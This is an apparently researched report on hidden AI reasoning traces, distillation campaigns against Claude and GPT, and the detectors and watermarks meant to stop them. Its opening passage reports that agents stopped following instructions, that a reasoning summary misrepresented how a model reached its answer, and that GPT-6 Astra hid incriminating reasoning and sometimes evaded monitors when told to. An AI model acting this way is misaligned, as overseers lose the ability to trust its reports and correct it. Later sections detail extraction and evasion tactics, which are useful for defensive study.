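Some users object to hidden reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when an agent works on its own for long periods. The trace often shows that an agent has stopped following instructions before its actions do, so a user who reads it can stop the agent before it deletes something.

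The blogger patrick (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, ran into the same problem when reviewing a past session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves a record of each session on the user's computer. Where patrick expected to find the agent's reasoning, the record contained only a 600-character encrypted block. Users can log what the agent received and did, but not why it did it.

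Summaries are a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. In one trace that Panfilov's team decoded, Opus 4.8 recognized a competition problem and wrote down the correct answer before trying to solve it. The summary left this out and described a methodical solution by geometry. The team found many unfaithful summaries but didn't measure how common they were.

OpenAI relies on reading GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, a check that it withholds from customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model describes monitoring of all its activity inside the company, including this reasoning, and automated monitoring for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. This gives customers some protection, but a customer knows what the agent was supposed to do in a particular project and may recognize a mistake that a general monitor would miss.

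Reading the full trace wouldn't catch everything either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Some of the GPT traces that Panfilov's team decoded were also in shorthand that would be hard for a person to follow.

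Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider publishing the reasoning of older models, so that many more people could study how models think. Older traces would presumably be less useful to a rival, but they would not help someone supervising an agent that runs on the newest model. Providers could also show full reasoning only to some customers, and according to patrick, Anthropic already does this for those with an enterprise agreement. Individual developers would still have to rely on summaries and on the provider's own monitoring.

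## Copying models through mass querying, 2024 to 2026

Even if a provider hides its model's reasoning traces, a rival can buy ordinary answers in bulk and train on them. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. The accusers published details of how many requests the companies sent and which models they targeted, but disclosed much less about how much the answers improved the companies' own models. Researchers have tried to measure that effect in separate experiments.

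### How a distillation campaign works

A company running a copying campaign first chooses tasks that cover the skill it wants to copy. It can write them itself or take them from a public collection such as OpenThoughts-114k, which covers mathematics, science, programming and logic. It then sends the tasks to the teacher model's API and saves the answers. Next, it filters the answers by removing refusals and duplicates, checking mathematical answers against known solutions and running tests on code.

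In the fourth step, the company fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. For a task $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to each token. If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Finally, the company tests the student on new tasks and compares the results with its scores before fine-tuning. If the student is still bad at geometry, the next round can ask the teacher for more geometry.

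Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can write new tasks for the student to practise on, or grade the student's own attempts to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way doesn't have to copy any of the teacher's wording, so this use of the teacher is harder to detect afterwards.

### Why anyone would copy a small model

Price is the obvious reason to query a small model. Suppose each answer takes 4,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning. Ignoring input costs, 10,000 answers would cost $20 from GPT-6 Luna and $2,000 from GPT-6 Astra. The buyer can also ask the small model each question several times and keep only the correct answers. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of solving a problem, four attempts per problem would solve about 97% of them, for $80.

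In practice, a small model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, which are the ones the student most needs to see solved. A stronger teacher can supply those solutions. The teacher's quality also matters more when no program can check the answers, as with legal advice or essays, because the buyer can't easily filter out a weaker teacher's mistakes.

A small model may also be easier to imitate. If its provider distilled it from a flagship, it already has some of the larger model's skills in a form that fits into a small network. Some jobs also don't require a flagship. For example, grading thousands of attempts against a checklist suits a cheap model because it takes many short answers.

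### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
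| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four fifths | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

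In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This gives the model being trained a worked solution to learn from, even if it isn't the reasoning Claude really used. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests it preferred to copy the strongest model available.

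Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and other technical clues. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans. These are plausible ways to identify a customer, but outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. They also can't tell how many of the exchanges involved Haiku, because Anthropic gave no breakdown by model.

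Anthropic could count the exchanges on its servers but could not observe the training that followed. Its claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models is therefore much less well supported than its count. Anthropic also has an interest in this claim, which it uses to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

### The US government's list of targets

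In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had made a similar accusation and that OpenAI had also accused Chinese companies. On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA gave a much more detailed account in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

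The advisory lists the models each company allegedly used as teachers. At least three of the lists include small ones.

| Company | Period | Small models on the list | Some of the larger models on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-20b | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
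| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 |

If the lists are right, these companies thought small models were worth querying even when they had access to the flagships. But the advisory doesn't specify how many requests went to each model or what the companies used the small ones for. gpt-oss-20b is also an odd entry in a list of API targets, since OpenAI released it for anyone to download.

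Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the advisory accuses Z.AI of using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus as teachers and collecting billions of tokens by mid-2026. The entry on MiniMax mixes distillation with the use of Claude Code to write the company's internal software, which a company can do without training any model on the output.

#### Dates that don't fit

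The advisory's claim that DeepSeek used the twelve American models it lists to train R1 and V3 can't be right as written. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, for example, and GPT-5 in August. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time.

DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 during 2025, so the newer teacher models could have contributed to later versions. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August or September, after the period given in the advisory, which ends in mid-2025. OpenAI also never sold models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini for the first, and GPT-4.1 nano for the second.

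MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a teacher of MiniMax's M2 model, released in October. StepFun's dates fit. Careless drafting could explain all of these mistakes, and they don't show that the campaigns never happened, but they make the advisory poor evidence of which teacher was used to train which student.

#### The training cost of DeepSeek-V3

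NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report does say that the figure covers only the model's official training, not earlier research and experiments. But the API bill for distilled data was probably small. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic detected had produced 10,000 tokens at $15 per million, a typical price for Claude Sonnet, the total would be $22,500. DeepSeek may have sent many more requests that Anthropic missed or used other providers as well, but even a hundred times as much data would have cost less than half of the $5.6 million. The advisory's criticism is stronger if "true cost" means what American companies spent developing the models that DeepSeek distilled.

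The agencies' boldest claim, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Scale alone is weak evidence for this. Billions of tokens is very little compared with the trillions used in a model's initial training, though it is a lot for fine-tuning, where 10,000 good examples can noticeably change a student model. Measuring how much distillation contributed to a model would require training it again without the distilled data.

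### Replies from China

The public replies have come mainly from the Chinese government. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress in AI to the country's own technological strength.

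The commerce ministry went into more detail, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that the accusations had no legal basis, that distillation is a common and neutral technique, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models themselves. The ministry defended distillation more than it denied the specific campaigns, and it didn't address the fake accounts. Its comparison with American companies also omits that many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for others to use, while the American providers forbid training rival models on their outputs.

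Few outside experts have taken a position on how much distillation explains. In ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, a commentator named Qian says only that beliefs about it now shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained the student models themselves and knew exactly what went into them.

### What a student learns from a teacher's answers

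In an early and influential paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not much of its knowledge. Human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and other skills, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training data didn't cover well.

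The same study found that imitation worked much better for a narrow task with plenty of matching examples, and that starting from a stronger student model helped more than adding imitation data. A company that has a good model of its own and wants to add a specific skill, such as using tools, is therefore in a much better position than the 2023 headline result suggests.

Newer teacher models write reasoning traces, which providers hide. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) showed that a student model can still benefit from approximate traces. The method is called trace inversion.

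The researchers first built an inversion model without access to the commercial model they were targeting. They gave an open-weight reasoning model 10,000 problems from OpenThoughts, recorded its full traces, and had a second model condense each trace into a short summary like those that commercial APIs return. They then trained the inversion model to reconstruct each full trace from the problem, summary and answer. Next, they sent 10,000 different problems to the target model and used the inversion model to expand its summaries and answers into long traces. Finally, they trained a student model on these traces and answers.

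To test the reconstructions, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as a target because its real traces are public. The traces averaged 6,131 tokens, and the summaries averaged 432. When just asked to write out the missing reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, produced only 979 tokens on average. After training on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it produced 4,972. The overlap with the real traces also rose from 35 to 53, on a scale where 100 means both texts contain the same tokens. This score ignores word order, so it doesn't measure whether the reconstructed argument followed the same steps.

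The student in the main tests was also Qwen2.5-7B. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems.

| Teacher | Trained without traces | Trained on reconstructed traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.4% | 76.0% |

The students without traces were trained on both answers and summaries in the first two rows, but only on answers in the last row. On JEEBench, a harder set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, reconstructed traces from GPT-5 mini raised the score from 11.7% to 42.3%. A Llama student with R1 as the teacher also improved on both tests, but not on a programming test.

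The MATH500 gains are smaller when measured from the student model's score before fine-tuning, which was 71.2% for Qwen. Training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone lowered that score, probably because Qwen learned to skip steps it used to write out. Training with the reconstructed traces raised it to 4.8 points above the original, or 24 more problems out of 500. With R1 as the teacher, the student's final score was almost the same as its original one.

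The inversion model learned from an open-weight model how to write traces, so the student's gain can't all be credited to OpenAI's model. Still, Zhang and colleagues showed that a small commercial model can be a useful teacher without revealing its reasoning. Their tests resembled the training problems, which fits the 2023 finding that imitation works best on tasks the data cover. Neither study shows that a rival could copy a flagship model's general ability this way.

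### Does Kimi K3 write like Claude?

Another approach is to check a finished model for signs that it was trained on another model's output. Panfilov and colleagues decoded Claude and GPT reasoning traces using cheaper models from the same families. They then compared the traces with the output of open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The advisory accuses both companies.

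Their main technique was prefilling. The researchers supplied the first few words of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and checked whether its output became more like the writing of the source of those words. If Kimi K3 had been trained on Claude's text, a few words in Claude's style might lead it to produce more text in that style.

#### Similar wording in the answers

In one test, the researchers gave Kimi K3 the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on 30 difficult questions, often only about five tokens, such as "The question asks about a". They generated up to 100 responses per question and selected the one whose visible answer shared the most words and short phrases with Opus's. They did the same without the opening words, and repeated the test with Inkling, another open-weight model.

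| Model | Questions | Overlap without Opus's opening | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |

The opening made Kimi K3's answer more like Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions. The researchers then swapped openings between Kimi K3 and Inkling to check whether Kimi K3 imitates any model whose words it receives. Neither model moved significantly towards the other. Inkling was at least as similar to Opus as Kimi K3 was at the start, but Kimi K3 stood out for how strongly it responded to the opening.

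#### Chances of an exact match

The team also calculated how many attempts each model would typically need to reproduce 16 consecutive tokens from Opus. Kimi K3 would need around ten billion for Opus's hidden reasoning, so there was no sign that it had memorized the traces. Given Opus's complete reasoning as context, it would need only about 100,000 attempts for the visible answer, which implies an average probability of about 49% per token. On the same task, GLM-5.2 would need about ten million attempts, while Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would each need more than $10^{14}$, which implies an average probability of at most 13% per token.

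On ten competition mathematics problems, Kimi K3 could also reproduce 16 tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol's answer in about 100 attempts, using only its own reasoning as context. No other model could do so within 100 million attempts. But this similarity may not have come from training on Sol. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna on July 9, 2026, and Moonshot published its paper on Kimi K3 later that month. If Sol came out at about the same time as Luna, Moonshot had little time to train on it, and the similarity more likely came from earlier GPT models or some other shared source.

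#### Similar style in the reasoning

The evidence from the reasoning itself is weaker. The team had the models solve 90 mathematics and programming problems, some of them after receiving four opening words from Opus or Sol. It then trained a simple classifier to tell two models' traces apart by their short letter sequences, and measured its success by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pair of traces, one from each model, in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

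With Opus's opening words, the AUC for telling GLM-5.2 from Opus fell from 0.99 to 0.94, and for Kimi K3 from 0.99 to 0.97. With Sol's opening words, the AUC for telling Kimi K3 from Sol fell from 0.97 to 0.93. The classifier could still usually tell the models apart, but the models did pick up a few mannerisms. Of the 40 phrases most characteristic of GLM-5.2 in this test, none were also characteristic of Opus without the opening words, but 15 were with them. Those 15 were variations on phrases like "hmm let me reconsider".

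Part of this change seems to be a general reaction to an unfamiliar opening. In a control test, four opening words from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, lowered Kimi K3's score against Opus to 0.96, a slightly larger drop than Opus's own words caused. They also cut Kimi K3's median reasoning length from 5,700 tokens to 3,500, compared with 2,500 after Opus's words.

#### Why the researchers gave no verdict

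Panfilov and colleagues call the results "suggestive but inconclusive" and say they can't establish that distillation occurred. The sample was small and mostly benchmark problems. The decoded traces may contain errors, and the team couldn't control how different companies' servers ran the models. Providers had fixed the flaw by the time of the analysis, so the team couldn't collect more traces.

A model can also come to sound like Claude without its developer mass-querying Claude. People post large amounts of Claude's output online, including the thousands of agent sessions that the same team collected from public sites, so a developer that uses recent web text or public datasets will train on some of it. Models from two companies might also develop similar habits if they are trained on similar problems with similar rewards, although that wouldn't easily explain why Kimi K3's answers moved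 towards Opus's and not Inkling's.

The strongest similarities were in the visible answers, which any customer can collect. Ordinary distillation or public copies of Claude's answers would explain them at least as well as stolen reasoning traces would. A more direct test for a teacher requires an earlier checkpoint from the student's line of models, which the team did not have. That test could identify the teacher, but not how much Kimi K3 gained from it. To measure the gain, Moonshot would have to compare versions trained with and without the teacher's answers.

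## Detecting and weakening extraction, and what the defences cost

Tests on a finished model seldom prove which model it was trained to copy, so providers also try to act earlier. They can look for suspicious patterns in queries, change the answers so that a model trained on them learns less, or hide a mark in the answers that will also appear in a copy's output. Researchers have usually tested each defence against only one or two attacks. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences under matched conditions and found that none worked well against every attack tried.

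### Six ways to copy a model

The benchmark's six attacks all had text-only access to the teacher and a main budget of 1,000 queries. Four used questions from a shared pool, 80% of which came from real chatbot conversations and the rest from public datasets. The teacher was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

In the table, accuracy is the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Fidelity measures how closely the student's answers resemble the teacher's, on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

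| Attack | Source of queries | What the student learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Shared pool | The teacher's answers as written | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Shared pool, put into templates | Only the extracted answer text | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| LoRD | Shared pool | Teacher's answers compared with its own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| SODA | Shared pool | Pairs in which the teacher's answer is the preferred one | 61.1% | 0.338 |
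| GAD | Shared pool | A second model that tries to tell student from teacher | 55.8% | 0.148 |
| QEDKS | Three seed questions, then templates and follow-ups | The teacher's answers as written | 59.1% | 0.349 |

The more elaborate training methods, LoRD and GAD, had lower average accuracy than plain imitation. More queries didn't help much either. The student model trained with SeqKD scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000, when 46% of the four-word sequences in its answers were repeats.

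These flat scores suggest that the attacks taught the student very little. Llama 3.1 could already handle such tests, and the results don't include its score before the attack. The problem is worse in the defence experiments, which used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Without a defence, SeqKD's student had a fidelity of −0.019, so its answers resembled the teacher's no more than unrelated text would.

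Light training probably explains this. The published settings imply about 31 weight updates for SeqKD and about 125 for QEDKS, which also used ten times the learning rate. A defence can't be tested well when little copying took place, so the QEDKS results are the most informative.

### Finding extraction in a window of traffic

A single extraction query usually looks ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst who backs up conclusions with data. It became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

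A detector can therefore judge a large batch of queries together. In June 2026, two of the benchmark's researchers and a colleague published one such method. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into an embedding and collect 1,500 of them into a window. They compare the window with past traffic that the provider believes to be honest, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

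$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $k$ is the similarity of two queries, and the bars denote averages. The queries $x$ and $x'$ come from the new window, and $y$ and $y'$ come from past traffic. If the new window resembles past traffic, the three averages are about equal, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose honest traffic is half coding and half writing, and that two queries have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. Two random honest queries then have an average similarity of 0.5. If an extractor sends a window of only coding queries, their average similarity is 1 to each other and 0.5 to past traffic. The score is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.5.

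If the extractor's queries make up only 10% of the window, coding rises from 50% to 55% of it, and the score falls to 0.005. A tenth of the extraction traffic produces a hundredth of the score, so diluting it with other queries is an effective way to hide it.

The provider sets the alarm threshold without any examples of attacks. It compares 1,000 pairs of honest windows and sets the threshold at the score that 95% of the pairs stay below. To score a new window, it averages 20 comparisons with past traffic. This averaging probably explains why only 0.3% of honest windows set off an alarm in the tests, rather than the 5% the threshold suggests.

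The tests covered 14 pairings of attack queries and honest queries. For comparison, the team adapted other detectors to the same windows:

| Detector | False alarms on honest windows | Detection at 5% extraction traffic | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
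| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

PRADA and SEAT come from research on image classifiers and did even worse with their original procedures. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help identify attackers. SEAT caught 15.0% of attackers and falsely flagged 14.3% of honest users.

The MMD detector needs a lot of traffic to find diluted attacks. On five of the pairings, when extraction queries made up 5% of traffic, it caught 74.4% of windows containing 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of those containing 100. It also depends on clean records of past traffic. Replacing 5% of those records with attack queries raised the false alarm rate to 62.7%, and replacing 10% raised it to 93.9%. An extractor who was already active when the provider collected its records could therefore ruin the detector.

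An extractor can also choose queries that look more like honest traffic. In one test this lowered detection at 5% from 84% to 70%, but the student's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%.

More fundamentally, the detector reacts to unusual questions, so it struggles to detect an extractor who asks ordinary ones. In the benchmark, it caught every batch of QEDKS queries, which have distinctive templates and follow-ups, but none of the SeqKD batches, which consisted largely of real users' questions. These batches held only 50 queries, but small windows alone don't explain the failure, because in the June tests the detector still caught nearly all pure attack traffic with windows of 100.

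The benchmark's false-alarm rates are of little use, because each was measured on only four honest batches. The MMD detector flagged none of the four, which is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 53%.

### One extractor in 10,000 accounts

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest customers if extractors are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and one in 10,000 belongs to an extractor. A detector that catches 99% of extractors and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts would give these results:

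| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extractors | 100 | 99 |
| Honest customers | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged accounts belong to extractors. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose about 100 honest customers for each extractor it removed.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to the June detector's 0.3% and catching every extractor would raise the share to about one in 31. But the 0.3% rate applies to each window of 1,500 queries. If the windows were independent, an honest customer who filled 100 of them would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

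Combining several kinds of evidence helps much more. Suppose the provider also checks for a second sign, such as a payment card shared with other flagged accounts, and that this sign has the same error rates. About half of the accounts that show both signs would belong to extractors. With a third such sign, the share would be 99%.

This calculation assumes that the signs are independent for honest customers, but often they aren't. Students on a university course may share a network and a payment method and ask nearly identical questions.

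### Answers that teach a student less

A provider could avoid having to detect extraction by changing everyone's answers in a way that hurts only those who train on them. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which would do this by changing how the server picks each token.

The provider doesn't know the extractor's student model, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. Let $\ell$ be the proxy's loss on some skill, such as mathematics, and let $g$ be the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. Training a student on token $v$ moves its weights in a direction that makes $v$ more likely. The harm to the skill is roughly proportional to how far the weights move along $g$.

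Calculating this separately for every possible token would be far too slow. But a token whose training moves the weights along $g$ also becomes more likely when the weights move along $g$. The provider can therefore prepare a second copy of the proxy, shifted a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$, and compare the two copies' probabilities:

$$\Delta_v = \frac{\ln p_{\theta + \epsilon g}(v) - \ln p_{\theta}(v)}{\epsilon}$$

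A slightly worse version of the proxy would favour tokens with a high $\Delta_v$. The server adds $\lambda \Delta_v$ to each token's logit before sampling, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

In the benchmark, $\lambda$ was 0.1. If two tokens are equally likely and have $\Delta$ values of 2 and −2, their probabilities change from 50% each to about 60% and 40%. This does no harm if both tokens are good, but if the first is a mistake that the model would make 1% of the time, its probability rises to about 1.5%, for honest customers as well as extractors.

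The benchmark also tested DOGe, which trains a model's final layer to produce less useful training text, and Trace Rewriting, in which a language model rewrites each finished answer. The table shows how much each defence changed the student's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Attack | Accuracy without a defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
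| QEDKS | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had a sizeable effect, and it also lowered that student's fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. DOGe made the QEDKS student slightly better. The other two students had learned so little that their small changes don't show whether the defences would work against a serious campaign. The benchmark also didn't measure whether the altered answers were worse for an honest reader, which a provider would need to know before using any of these methods.

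#### A "lossless" version

Diao and colleagues propose a method that leaves each customer's answers statistically unchanged. The server normally picks tokens using fresh random numbers for every request. Their method instead derives these numbers from a secret key, the general meaning of the query and the number of similar queries the account has already sent.

Two accounts that each send their fifth query of a certain kind therefore get the same random numbers. One customer's successive answers still vary as usual, but an extractor with many accounts collects answers that depend on each other.

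In a simplified version without prompts, an extractor who requests 200 samples from each of 50 accounts pays for 10,000 but receives at most 200 different ones, because every account gets the same series. Diao and colleagues prove bounds on the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data. Under standard assumptions, the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$ with independent samples and $1/\sqrt{200}$ with shared ones, so sharing makes it about seven times larger.

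With real prompts, the penalty depends on how much the accounts' queries overlap. The researchers report that the method substantially lowered the student models' scores on mathematics and programming tests. The teacher was a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

An extractor could respond by giving each account a different subject, so that few queries fell into the same group. But that would make each account's traffic more concentrated and easier to detect with a window detector. The defence has no effect when a customer asks the model always to choose the likeliest token, because that choice uses no random numbers.

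The guarantee of no loss also covers only one account at a time. A company that requests product names through a separate account for each employee would get less variety than it paid for. In principle, someone could also repeat another user's query at the same point in the count and receive the same answer.

### Marks that survive in a copy

Other defences try to make the student recognizable rather than less capable. One common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a new set of "green" tokens from the vocabulary at each step. The server adds a small amount to the green tokens' logits, so they appear more often than they would by chance. A student trained on such text may pick up the same preference, an effect researchers call radioactivity.

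In the benchmark's version, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and the server adds 2 to those tokens' logits. If all tokens were otherwise equally likely, this would raise the share of green tokens from 25% to 71%. Much weaker traces can still be detected in a long enough text. If 28% of a student's tokens are green, the chance of a share at least that high without a watermark is about 1 in 70 for 1,000 tokens, and less than 1 in 100 billion for 10,000 tokens.

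These probabilities assume that each token is independent evidence, and they can be badly misleading when that assumption is false. In the benchmark, the QEDKS student trained on watermarked text had a p-value of $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$, but one trained on text with no watermark had almost the same p-value, $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$, or about one in 38 million. A provider that relied on this test would have made a false accusation of copying. Repeated phrases in the second student's output may have caused its low p-value, since the test counts each repetition as new evidence.

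The watermark was not clearly detectable in the other students. SeqKD's p-value was 0.32 with the watermark and 0.36 without it. GINSEW, which hides a wave of secret frequency in the token probabilities, gave a signal-to-noise ratio below $10^{-19}$ for every student in this comparison. ADFP, a fingerprint related to antidistillation sampling, never came close to statistical significance.

These failures conflict with earlier research. According to Diao and colleagues, Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that traces persisted even when only a small part of a student's training data was watermarked. Both results are plausible, because a student that receives 31 weight updates may not absorb a faint pattern that it would learn with longer training.

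#### Questions that should expose a relative

DuFFin examines a suspect model after training, without altering the teacher's answers. In the benchmark, each suspect answered 508 multiple-choice questions, and DuFFin measured how often it chose the same option as the teacher.

| Model | Role in the test | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not extracted | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Not extracted | 54.7% |
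| QEDKS student | Extracted | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Not extracted | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not extracted, the students' starting point | 27.8% |
| SODA student | Extracted | 25.4% |
| SeqKD student | Extracted | 25.2% |

A randomly chosen copy would score higher than a randomly chosen control only 17% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. However, three of the four controls are Qwen models, like the teacher. The small model that most resembled the teacher was its official sibling, which had copied nothing in this experiment. A test based on agreement can't distinguish an illicit copy from a legitimate relative, or from any good model that gets the same questions right.

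#### Rewriting the answers first

An extractor who suspects a watermark can paraphrase the answers before training on them. In the benchmark, Liu and colleagues tried a paraphrasing model and translation into French and back. With the radioactivity watermark, paraphrasing cut the student's fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173 and its accuracy by 2 points. Translation cut fidelity to 0.088 and accuracy by 9.4 points.

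Translation also raised the watermark's p-value from 0.31 to 0.80, but the watermark was already undetectable before translation, so there was no evidence to remove. The test does show that an extractor who translates answers to remove a watermark can lose much of what it was trying to copy.

### Bans, identity checks and shared indicators

In their public statements, providers put more weight on who sends the queries than on the methods in the benchmark. Anthropic says it has built classifiers for patterns typical of distillation, including requests for step-by-step reasoning, and separate tools for finding coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's alleged campaign, the accounts had synchronized traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. Extra evidence of this kind makes a flag much more reliable.

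Limits on individual accounts are much less effective. The campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Spread over 90 days, that would be about seven a day, which few rate limits would stop. The average account's total also wouldn't fill one of the June detector's 1,500-query windows, so a provider would have to link the accounts before examining their traffic together.

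OpenAI says it combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement to give distillers less material and make it slower and more expensive to collect. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the company bans whole networks of linked accounts at once, totalling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the rate rose sharply in the summer.

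That aim is more realistic than stopping them altogether, because resellers replace banned accounts. When a provider removes a reseller's whole network, the reseller's unrelated customers also lose service, and some of them may not know how the reseller gets its access. The number of bans doesn't show how many honest customers lost access, and Anthropic's post gives no figure for mistaken bans.

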